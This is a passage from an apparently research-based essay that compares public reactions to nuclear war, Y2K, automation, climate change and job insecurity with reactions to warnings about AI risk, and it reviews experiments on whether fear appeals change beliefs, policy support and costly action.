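A small minority of Americans did act. In 1983 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared people who campaigned against nuclear weapons with survivalists, who built shelters and stored food. Both groups thought nuclear war fairly likely, and each took the kind of action it believed could work. The activists believed that people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one, and the survivalists believed the opposite.

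The survivalists were fatalistic about the war, which they blamed on historical forces that neither citizens nor governments controlled. They were not passive, however, and they reported little worry. Activists often reported more worry and anger than other people, but less hopelessness. In a separate, preliminary survey that Fiske describes, people who favoured disarmament were the most anxious group. Another group, the "altruistic fatalists", thought war was quite possible and could not be prevented. They resolved to do some good in the meantime and were not very anxious.

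The comparison also suggests why AI might produce more helplessness than nuclear weapons did. People who doubt that anyone can prevent a nuclear war can still build a shelter, but a shelter is no use to those who expect AI to kill everyone, so they have nothing left to do if they also doubt that anyone can prevent it.

It is uncertain how much these beliefs caused people to act. Activists also tended to have a strong sense of control over their lives, friends and family who approved, and experience of other political activity. Their confidence could have come from a few successful campaigns. If so, persuading people who feel helpless that nuclear war is preventable would not lead them to campaign.

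Private preparation becomes common when a threat suddenly seems close. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, nearly a quarter of the Czech university students surveyed for *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* began preparing for a nuclear accident. Some bought food or protective equipment, but the survey also counted looking up the nearest bomb shelter as preparation.

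### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. More than 80 million people watched, and dozens of researchers had prepared to study their reactions. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random national telephone surveys just before and just after the broadcast. They found no change in people's views on nuclear war or weapons and no new campaign against nuclear weapons. The one surprise was a gain for President Reagan, whose nuclear build-up the film's supporters had hoped to discredit.

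Fiske reports that study after study found the film did not change people's views on policy. It did make viewers think more about nuclear war and picture a bleaker aftermath. Some viewers called an antinuclear telephone number, mostly for information. But people who had not watched also thought more about nuclear war and felt more hopeless, so the publicity around the film probably mattered more than the film itself. The extra attention faded within several weeks, and people's belief that they could influence matters of war and peace did not change.

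The AI warnings of September 2026 may follow the same course, with a few weeks of intense attention and little lasting change in opinion. But there is reason to expect more from them, because they were news to many of the people who saw them, whereas Americans in 1983 had heard about nuclear war for decades. According to a master's thesis by Powell, fear of nuclear war had already peaked the year before the film.

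### What the waiting did to health and savings

The best evidence that nuclear anxiety harmed anyone comes from a Finnish study, *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004). In the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991, the researchers asked students at ten high schools how often they had feared nuclear war in the past month. In 1995 they sent a mental health questionnaire to those who had agreed to a follow-up, and they analysed 626 of the replies.

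| Feared nuclear war in 1990–91 | People | High distress score in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% |

Students with anxious temperaments are more likely both to fear war and to become ill. After the researchers allowed for anxious temperament and immature ways of coping, weekly fear of war still doubled the odds of a high score, which would raise a rate of 24% to about 39%.

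The title says that the fear "increases the risk", but the article leaves open whether the fear caused the later trouble or was an early sign of it. The researchers excluded students who had already used mental health services, but they did not give the 1995 questionnaire at the start, so some students may have been just as distressed in 1990. The Cold War was over by 1995, which makes it a little harder to see how the fear itself could still be causing harm. The researchers could have also asked about an unrelated fear, such as plane crashes. If that fear had predicted distress equally well, the link between fear and distress would have had little to do with nuclear war.

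*Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) reports a survey of 3,091 adults taken three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. Those who feared nuclear war more were more likely to have symptoms of depression. The link was about as strong for fear of conventional war, so it did not depend on the prospect of annihilation. As with AI anxiety, a single survey cannot show whether the fear or the symptoms came first.

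People who expect a catastrophe might also stop saving for a future they may not have. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) compared American saving rates with press coverage of nuclear war and with the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* think the world is to disaster. Americans saved less when the threat seemed greater, though the economist Joel Slemrod did not regard his tests as conclusive. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared 19 mostly rich countries. The net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower for each additional ten percentage points of the population that thought a world war likely. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) found a similar pattern among individual Americans.

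The size of the effect is hard to believe. Russett and Slemrod report that 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years, and that only 29% did in 1989. If the estimate for countries applied to this fall of 23 points, American saving should have risen by a great deal:

*23 × 0.41 ≈ 9.4 percentage points*

Americans saved less at the end of the 1980s than in 1983. The survey questions were not identical, and taxes, share prices and much else changed in those years, but an effect of that size should still have been visible. Countries with greater fear of war probably differed in other ways that also lowered saving.

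It is unclear whether expecting an AI transition makes people save more or less. People who expect extinction have less reason to save, as do people who expect machines to make everyone rich, but people who expect to lose their jobs have more. These effects could cancel out in national statistics even if many households changed their plans.

### How the nuclear freeze turned fear into a demand

Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that American peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons on its own. At a meeting of these groups in December 1979, Randall Forsberg, a young arms-control researcher, proposed that they instead call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together. She predicted that the great majority of Americans would agree. Her proposal answered the objection, which Vinge later raised about AI, that if one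 country holds back, another will get ahead.

The nuclear freeze campaign began with small votes that it could win. In November 1980, a freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that it also carried 30 of the 33 communities there that chose Reagan for president the same day. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it. That June, nearly a million people marched in New York, and in the autumn voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum.

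A worried person could therefore go to a town meeting, raise her hand and see her side win that evening. In Bandura's account, success of this kind is the strongest source of self-efficacy. Forsberg's demand also fitted what people already believed, so the campaign did not have to frighten or convert most of its supporters. Maar cites a *Newsweek* poll from March 1982 in which 60% favoured a freeze, although 43% had not heard of the campaign.

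Historians disagree about whether the nuclear freeze movement worked. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. Reagan won re-election easily and never negotiated a freeze. Wittner, who is sympathetic to the movement, thinks it succeeded anyway. In April 1982, soon after a freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began to say that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and by the early 1990s both countries had cut their arsenals and stopped testing. Other historians credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons.

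The change in Reagan's language is the better evidence, because internal memos show that the campaign worried his staff. But according to Maar, they also show that one aide wanted to adopt the word "freeze" to win the "propaganda battle". Maar argues that Reagan's 1983 missile shield plan then took away the campaign's momentum, while sympathetic politicians watered down its demand. The treaties are weaker evidence, since they came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, when the movement was already shrinking. Wittner replies that Gorbachev had absorbed the movement's ideas and met its leaders. That may be true, but Forsberg's plan had been to win American elections, which it did not do.

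### The automation alarm of 1964

In the early 1960s Americans worried that machines would take their jobs. McGee calls this an "automation panic" in *Confronting Automation*. On 9 March 1964 President Johnson asked Congress for a commission on the subject. In his letter he wrote of lost jobs and "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty". Thirteen days later the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, writers and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling, told him in a memorandum that a commission would not be enough.

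The committee argued that computers and self-regulating machines could together produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Most people had a claim on those goods only through their jobs, so as the jobs disappeared, they would be unable to buy what the machines made. Society would therefore have to give them an income in some other way. Otherwise, the committee expected "unprecedented economic and social disorder". As evidence, it pointed to an unemployment rate that had stayed at 5.5% or more throughout the decade, and it estimated that twice as many people wanted work as the official figures showed. It also quoted the Secretary of Labor, who had said that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma.

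Unemployment instead fell to about 5% by August 1964, when Johnson signed the law creating the commission, and to 3.8% by February 1966, when the commission reported, according to the Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog. The introduction to the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) attributes the fall to tax cuts and other government policies that increased spending. The committee had mistaken several years of weak demand for a permanent change in what machines could do.

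The commission still saw cause for concern, and recommended government jobs for people whom nobody else would hire and a minimum income for families. But Congress never adopted a general income floor, and with unemployment so low, it faced little pressure to. The public seems to have worried more about current unemployment than about the distant future, and to have lost interest when unemployment fell.

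This makes the episode weak evidence about how people feel while they wait for a threat. The memorandum records what a few intellectuals expected, and hardly anyone asked ordinary workers whether they were worried. The episode is also a poor guide to whether AI will replace workers. The Secretary of Labor was wrong about the machines of 1964, but a model that solves open problems in mathematics has passed the standard he had in mind.

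### A threat with a date and a remedy

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is also often cited as a technological scare that came to nothing. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 many computers might have treated the year as 1900. People feared failures in banks, power stations and aircraft. By common estimates, companies and governments worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars finding and correcting the faulty code.

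As the date approached, people grew calmer. In December 1998, about a third of Americans polled by Gallup expected major problems, and a year later fewer than a tenth did. In the pain experiments, by contrast, dread seemed to rise steeply as the shock came near, probably because the participants could do nothing about it, while the public in 1999 kept hearing that another bank or airline had fixed its systems.

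The year 2000 computer bug caused few serious failures. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money spent on repairs was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done little also came through well. Defenders of the effort replied that those countries relied less on old computers and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Both may be partly right. The lack of serious failures could not settle the matter, because it would be expected whether the repairs had worked or most of them had been unnecessary.

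Engineers preparing for Y2K could set a computer's clock forward to 2000, see what broke, fix it and test again. By contrast, nobody can run a superintelligence in advance to see whether people would keep control of it, and AI researchers do not agree on what the fix would be.

### Climate change

The largest body of recent research on waiting for a global threat concerns climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 1,000 people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries. Of all respondents, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than half said it made them feel powerless, and about 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. More than 45% said that their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

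These figures need the same caution as those on AI. The participants came from online panels. The question about daily life covered everything from sleeping and eating to having fun, so a student who enjoyed a holiday less and a student who could not get out of bed could both answer yes. Young people in countries that already have severe floods and heat are reacting partly to present danger. The answers do not show whether worried participants did anything about their worry.

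Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) asked that too, in a survey of 12,246 people, mostly students, in 32 countries. More climate anxiety went with:

- lower mental wellbeing in 31 countries
- everyday behaviour that helps the environment, such as saving energy, in 24
- environmental activism in 12

Climate anxiety was associated with feeling worse in almost every country, but with political action in far fewer. Many of the twelve countries were prosperous European democracies, where people can protest safely and have some reason to think their government will respond.

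However, the counts exaggerate the contrast. They include only correlations that were statistically significant within a country, which with about 380 people per country had to be about 0.1 or more. Anxious people may have been slightly more active in some of the other 20 countries without the survey detecting it. Also, since everyone answered only once, activism may have made people anxious, for example by leading them to read more about the climate.

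Emma Sciberras and Julian Fernando (2022) used data collected from the same Australian adolescents from age 10 or 11 to 18 or 19. Those who had worried a lot about the climate throughout had more symptoms of depression at the end, but they also followed news and politics more closely. Lasting worry can evidently accompany both distress and engagement in the same person, so a programme that only tried to reduce the worry might reduce the engagement too.

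A person who fears climate change can eat less meat or take the train and feel that she has done her small part. People who fear AI have hardly any equivalent, because giving up a chatbot does little to slow the companies that build it. If everyday action relieves some climate anxiety, people anxious about AI don't get that relief.

### Waiting to lose a job

For many people, the expected transition mainly means losing their work, and the evidence on that threat is stronger. In 2016 Tae Jun Kim and Olaf von dem Knesebeck pooled studies that followed people over time. Compared with people in secure jobs, those who feared losing their jobs had about 1.3 times the odds of later depressive symptoms. For unemployed people, the figure was about 1.2. The results suggest that job insecurity can do about as much harm as unemployment, but they don't show that it does more, because the margins of error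 overlap.

Gloomy people may be more likely both to expect dismissal and to become depressed. A study of British civil servants largely avoids this problem. Jane Ferrie and colleagues (1995) already had health records for office staff in 20 government departments in London when the government decided to privatise one of them. The threat to the 666 participants in that department did not result from their choices or temperament. While they waited to hear what would happen to them, and before anyone had lost a job, their ratings of their own health tended to get worse compared with those of the other staff.

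The civil servants' situation is the closest parallel to that of the translator who expects AI to end her career, or of the young mathematicians who think their chances of an academic post are falling. It suggests that the forecast can harm them even if it turns out to be wrong. But the civil servants faced a specific decision about their own department. A general prediction that AI will take most jobs someday may affect people less until their own employer begins to talk about it.

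### What separated the engaged from the resigned

The table sets the cases beside the expected AI transition.

| Threat | Date known? | Remedy known? | Who could act | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No | Disputed | Governments, under some public pressure | Most supported a freeze and carried on; a few campaigned or built shelters |
| Automation in the 1960s | No | Yes, in hindsight: more spending | National government | Government cut taxes and appointed a commission |
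| Y2K | Yes | Yes | Programmers and their employers | Specialists fixed the code; the public grew calmer |
| Climate change | No single date | Yes, but costly | Governments and companies; households a little | Many worried and changed habits; fewer protested |
| Privatised department | Roughly | Not by the staff | Ministers | Staff kept working; their health got worse |
| AI transition | No, and forecasts move | Disputed | A few companies and governments | Most support rules; few treat AI as a leading issue |

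The people who acted mostly had a particular thing to do and some reason to expect that it would work. Programmers had code to fix, for example, and supporters of the nuclear freeze had town meetings to attend. The amount of fear does not explain who acted, since ordinary Americans expected to die in a nuclear war and did nothing, while survivalists were busy preparing and hardly worried. Getting people to think about the danger, as the film *The Day After* did for a few weeks, was not enough either.

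The survivalists also fit this description, so a sense of efficacy does not guarantee that people will try to prevent the danger. Their actions depend on which remedy they believe in. People who think they can protect only themselves from AI may put their effort into savings and rural property and leave policy to others.

Most of this evidence compares people who had already chosen to act with people who had not. Even when researchers raised fear deliberately, the results could be uneven. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a doctoral dissertation from the 1980s, describes an experiment in which frightening people made women more active and men less active.

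### Choosing an analogy to fit a conclusion

People who think fears about AI are exaggerated usually mention Y2K and the automation fears of 1964, while people who think they are justified mention climate change or the times nuclear war nearly started by accident. Both groups can find respectable sources, and neither is likely to mention the other's cases. It is fairer to write down which features matter before looking at how each case ended. Nuclear weapons are the closest case if the main concern is that a few actors control a danger nobody can safely test, and automation is the closest if the main concern is that employers can replace people with machines.

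The right earlier case to compare with AI also depends on the question. The case of the London civil servants can help predict how a threatened worker will feel, but not whether AI will escape human control.

This history is also a poor guide to the danger itself, because people can study only the catastrophes that left survivors. Suppose ten civilisations each face a threat that could kill everyone, and five die out. Historians in the other five will all see a fear that did not come true, and may well conclude that such fears are always exaggerated, although half were correct. The fact that every earlier fear of extinction has proved wrong is therefore very weak evidence about the next one.

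## Experiments on what warnings make people do

Experiments can show how a warning changes what people do, because researchers choose at random who receives it. The history of campaigns against nuclear weapons can't show how a warning would have affected people who didn't join, because the campaigners chose to take part. Researchers have run hundreds of these experiments with messages about health, and more recently some with messages about the climate and AI. Most measured what people believed or said they would support, and far fewer measured whether people then did anything that took effort.

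### Two reviews of frightening messages

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message, about smoking or dangerous driving for example, with people who received a milder message or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. If you pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the frightening message will be closer to the recommendation about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

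Frightening messages had a larger effect when they also told people that they could follow the advice or that it would work (0.43) than when they did not (0.21). Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired. They also found no benefit in using a very frightening message instead of a moderately frightening one, but that comparison was based on only 21 samples and had a wide margin of error.

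Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion from far fewer studies. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did, and six qualified. A greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (0.31), and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (0.71). When efficacy was low, a greater threat seemed to make behaviour worse, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

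The reviews may differ because "no efficacy statement" and "low efficacy" are different conditions. A person who reads about tetanus and is advised to get vaccinated already knows where the clinic is and assumes that vaccines work, so the message can leave that out. To create low efficacy, experimenters have to make people doubt the remedy. A less likely explanation is that attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' breakdown, messages that stressed both how bad a danger was and how likely it was to affect the reader changed behaviour at least as much as attitudes.

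Experiments that varied both threat and efficacy give some support to each side. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 study of anti-smoking messages, a greater threat had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when efficacy was high (0.81), with nearly 280 people in each comparison. In a 1966 study by Chu, a greater threat changed behaviour at every level of efficacy, but the effect rose from 0.36 at the lowest level to 1.71 at the highest. Six studies are therefore too little evidence to conclude that threat works *only* when efficacy is high. The claim that efficacy makes threats work better is much safer, and Witte's model also predicts it.

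About two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence that their government will regulate AI effectively. A warning about AI without advice on what to do may therefore put many of its readers in something like the low-efficacy condition, which is the condition the two reviews disagree about most.

The health messages also differ from warnings about AI in the actions they recommended. Frightening messages had about twice the effect when they recommended something people need to do only once (0.43) as when they recommended something people must keep doing (0.21). Signing a petition is a one-time action, like getting vaccinated, but campaigning every week is a continuing one, like exercising. Most of the health messages also concerned the reader's own body. In a 1965 experiment by F. A. Powell, a threat to the listener's family had a large effect (0.84) and a threat to the nation had almost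 none (0.01), but each comparison included fewer than 30 people, so this is only weak evidence.

*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. Frightening messages generally improved attitudes toward vaccination and intentions to get vaccinated. Only one study, by Sato and Takasaki, recorded whether people got vaccinated. It found that a flipchart with a frightening message did no better than one without.

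### A gloomy message about the climate

The best comparison of what people say with the effort they make comes from an experiment on climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a literary passage. Everyone then reported their beliefs, the policies they supported, and whether they would share a piece of climate information on social media.

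Finally, participants could choose to do a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished. Participants could stop at any point, and about half finished the maximum of eight pages.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by about 12 percentage points, more than anything else in the experiment. But it reduced the number of trees people planted, and none of the 11 approaches increased that number. The largest gains in belief and policy support were only 2.3 and 2.6 points on scales from 0 to 100. Among people who already doubted climate change, the gloomy message lowered support for climate policies.

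Other results from Vlasceanu and colleagues count against one explanation they mention, that gloom makes people talk more and do less because it makes them feel helpless. Writing a hopeful letter to a child of the next generation also reduced tree planting, and so did an invitation to work together. The approaches that reduced planting were the ones that took the longest to complete. Participants expected to spend about 15 minutes on the study, and those who had already spent five minutes on a letter may have wanted to finish.

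The researchers tried to correct for this by adjusting for the time each person spent. Some of the harmful effects remained, and five other approaches now seemed to increase planting. But participants partly chose how long they spent, and those who read slowly and carefully may also be the ones who work through eight pages of numbers. The adjustment can't fully separate the two. A control text as long as the gloomy message would have been a better solution.

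The result on sharing is also narrower than it looks. The gloomy message made participants more likely to say they would share a tip that cutting out meat and dairy for two meals a day could reduce the carbon emissions from food by 60%. They weren't asked whether they would pass on the gloomy message itself.

Neither academics nor members of the public accurately predicted the effects on tree planting among the American participants. Confident theories about what a warning will make people do, including a warning about AI, therefore deserve some suspicion. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports a later tournament of the same kind, in which telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote this approach.

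### Changing beliefs about AI

In March 2026 the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a public event at Harvard. Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for the title's claim for 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 more. Before and after, audience members anonymously estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

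Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people who answered both times didn't change their answer.

The median jumped because people chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. The range from 40% to 60% counted as 50%, and the next one up counted as 70%. With 89 people, the median is the 45th-lowest answer. If exactly 45 people are in the 50% range or below it, the median is 50%. If one of them then moves from 50% to 70%, the median becomes 70%, while the average rises by 20 ÷ 89, or about 0.2 percentage points.

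More people moved up (29) than down (6). Those who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average, and none of them moved down. None of the ten self-described experts moved up. But there was no control group, and people who have just listened to an hour of argument may feel they are expected to give a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the comparison leaves out half of the roughly 180 people there. If such an event had more applicants than seats, the organisers could assign the seats by lottery and put the same question to everyone who applied. They could ask again a month later, and also ask what people had done since.

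In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, the readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if the reading had changed this view as if it had not. Readers also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, but this result is weaker because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the reading changed opinions about whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the articles' subject.

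These 97 people were in a side test of whether one session of reading could change anybody's mind. The main experiment tested the effect of writing about AI as if it were a person, a habit of journalists that critics often say misleads the public. Hou and colleagues gave 718 people articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Some versions said that nobody understands how the models "think", and others said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured no difference. Rewriting articles in drier language therefore seems unlikely to calm readers much, at least within one session. Wording could have a larger effect on people who read such articles every day for years.

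Another common complaint is that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. People read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which worried people more than catastrophe did.

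This is good evidence that individuals can worry about both. It doesn't settle whether a legislature or a newspaper can attend to both, because a person can rate every danger on a list highly, but a committee that spends its session on one bill has no time for another.

Using AI seems to have the opposite effect from reading warnings about it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had 1,041 British adults do three office tasks in July 2023 and encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT. That half became less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity and less likely to want government limits on it. They did not become more afraid for their own jobs. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT was also far weaker in 2023 than it is today, so a similar session now might impress people more and reassure them less.

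### Job losses, petitions and democracy

The largest test of political messages about AI is *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). In the autumn of 2024 the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Everyone except a control group read a statement from an invented politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy, with no mention of extinction. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The balanced version combined the two.

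The researchers then asked participants whether they thought politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows the control group's percentages and each statement's effect in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no reliable change |
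| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign, which fits the claim in the paper's subtitle that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". The pessimistic statement, which is the nearest to a warning, persuaded people that somebody should do something about AI but had no measurable effect on their own willingness to sign. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 2.5 points in each direction, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

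One possible reason is that every statement ended with a promise. A reader who has just seen a politician promise to protect workers may feel that the problem is being dealt with. The researchers could have tested this by giving some participants the same prediction without the promise.

About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only around 3% signed on the website. The link came at the end of the survey, and the researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read. The experiment therefore shows how political messages change people's intention to sign, but not whether they change actual signing.

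Two or three months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences between the groups in what they wanted politicians to do. With about 750 people per group, they would probably have detected an effect of the original size, but might have missed one half as large. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, so people had other things to think about.

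Experiments on automation in general suggest that warnings change some political opinions but not others. Haslberger and colleagues describe studies by Zhang in which information about automation risks changed people's factual beliefs but not the policies they preferred. They also cite work by Gallego and colleagues in which such information increased support for slowing technology down but not for compensating workers. Battiston and colleagues mention a similar result from Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of language models doing the main tasks of their own occupations. The videos changed the workers' views on restricting technology but not on traditional redistribution. This is encouraging for campaigners who want to slow AI, since frightened workers seem more willing to support limits on technology than a bigger welfare state.

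However, warnings about job losses may do political harm. Christoph Fuchs and colleagues asked 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States to consider a future in which AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, or one in which it creates more than it eliminates. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* reports that people given the first scenario trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. In Britain the effect was "very large", although the article gives no number.

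The article's title goes well beyond this result. The experiment compared a bleak future with a rosy one, so the gap could mean that the bleak scenario lowered trust, that the rosy one raised it, or both. Without a group that read neither, we can't tell how much harm the warning did. The participants were also picturing a future in which the political system had presumably failed to protect workers, which is a reasonable ground for thinking less of it, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would stop voting.

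The results on participation and petitions conflict less than they seem to. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement came with a politician's promise to act, while a bare scenario of mass job losses offers no remedy. The evidence about efficacy suggests that the bare scenario would discourage people more. But the two studies also differed in their questions and comparison groups, so the promise may not explain the different results.

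### Saying that nothing can stop it

People can be warned that AI could kill everyone without being told that it will arrive whatever they do. None of the AI experiments above varied whether people were told AI is inevitable while keeping the described danger the same, so they can't show whether that message makes people give up.

*Wired to fail?* (2026) describes a related trial on climate change, planned for spring 2026. It deals with the popular idea that evolution left people unable to respond to distant, abstract threats. The researchers suspected that this idea could be self-fulfilling, because readers might conclude that failure is natural. They planned to give one group a text promoting the idea, another a text about successful climate campaigns, and a third an unrelated text, and then measure fatalism, collective efficacy, support for policies and intentions to act. The conference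 abstract gives no results.

The trial is about the claim that inaction is inevitable, which differs from the claim that warming is inevitable. People make both kinds of claim about AI. Vinge argues that people will fail to stop the technology because competition will always defeat a ban. The other kind is the idea that intelligence must keep increasing by some law of nature, so people could not stop it even if they tried. A reader can answer Vinge's argument by pointing to a treaty that held, but it is hard to see what would answer the claim about a law of nature.

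In a similar, older experiment, reported in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave students articles on global warming that began the same way but ended with either devastation or possible solutions. The bleak ending made some students more sceptical that warming was real, particularly those who believed strongly that the world is just. This looks like what Witte calls fear control, in which people deal with their fear by doubting the warning. But the study was small, and the endings differed in both how frightening they were and how much hope they offered.

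The evidence is a little better for the opposite message, that collective action can succeed. When Vlasceanu and colleagues tested this message, it increased support for climate policies and strengthened belief in climate change even among sceptics. But like the other approaches in that experiment, it did not lead people to plant more trees.

Armin Granulo, who worked with Fuchs, proposes telling the public that the course of AI is not fixed and that democratic choices can shape it. The idea is sensible, but his experiments did not test it because they compared job losses with job gains. A proper test would give everyone the same description of the danger and vary only whether the outcome sounds certain. Researchers would need to count private preparations, like those of the nuclear survivalists, as well as political action, because a message of inevitability might leave people just as active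 but lead them to focus on their finances or buy supplies instead of campaigning.

### Belief, policy support and costly action

The table sets out what the main experiments found for each kind of outcome.

| Study and message | Belief or concern | Stated policy support | Costly action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vlasceanu and colleagues: gloomy climate message | Little or no change | Little or no change; lower among sceptics | Fewer trees planted |
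| Hoes and Gilardi: headlines about catastrophe | More concern about catastrophe | Not the main question | Not measured |
| Kestin and Soares: talk and discussion | Average risk estimate up 6 points | Agreement that the risk should be a global priority up from 93% to 96% | Not measured |
| Hou and colleagues: articles on catastrophic risk | More negative view of AI's effect on society | Not measured | Not measured |
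| Battiston and colleagues: pessimistic statement | 12 points more likely to mention job losses | Demand for intervention up 7 points | Signatures counted, but not by group |

Warnings about AI can change what people believe within an hour and raise support for doing something about it, but there is almost no evidence on whether they lead people to take action that requires time, effort or money. Belief, support and action don't reliably change together. If a warning raises support for regulation by seven points, these experiments don't justify expecting seven more people in every hundred to come to a campaigner's meetings.

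The effect of warnings on action is hard to measure partly because few people act, so experiments need many participants. Suppose 3% of people who read an ordinary message about AI sign a real petition, and a warning raises this to 4%, which gives the campaign a third more signatures. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each of two groups. That is about 10,600 in total, nearly as many as Battiston and colleagues had across four groups.

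Nearly all of these studies also question people too soon after the message. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, about 80% of the samples with a known delay (194 of 244) were questioned on the same day. Participants in the AI experiments mostly answered within minutes. An opinion can fade within weeks, as may have happened after the political statements, and a decision to join a group might take weeks to form. People also see more than one warning about AI. By the end of September 2026, a person who followed the news had seen dozens, along with rebuttals, jokes and advertisements for the products concerned.

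A campaign group could run a better experiment with its own mailing list. It could randomly split the list into thirds and send one third a warning about AI, another an invitation to a meeting with the date, the place and the number of neighbours who had promised to come, and the last both. A month later, the organisers would count how many people from each third had attended. People on such a list are already interested, so the result wouldn't apply to the general public, but it would show whether the warning, the invitation or the combination gets people to attend.

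## What fear does to a society's response to AI risk

A few thousand active people, one senator or a company's lobbyists can influence a government more than millions who are frightened but stay at home. Knowing how individuals react to warnings therefore doesn't settle whether fear helps a society deal with AI. Writers on the subject make four main arguments: that fear makes it easier for politicians to act, that it makes people withdraw, that it leads to bad rules or too much trust in strong leaders, and that fear of another country's AI speeds up the race to develop it. All four could be true of different people or at different times.

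### Fear as political pressure

People who want to sound the alarm argue roughly as follows:

1. Warnings lead some people to put pressure on politicians.
2. Under pressure, politicians do things they would otherwise find too costly.
3. At least some of those things reduce the danger.

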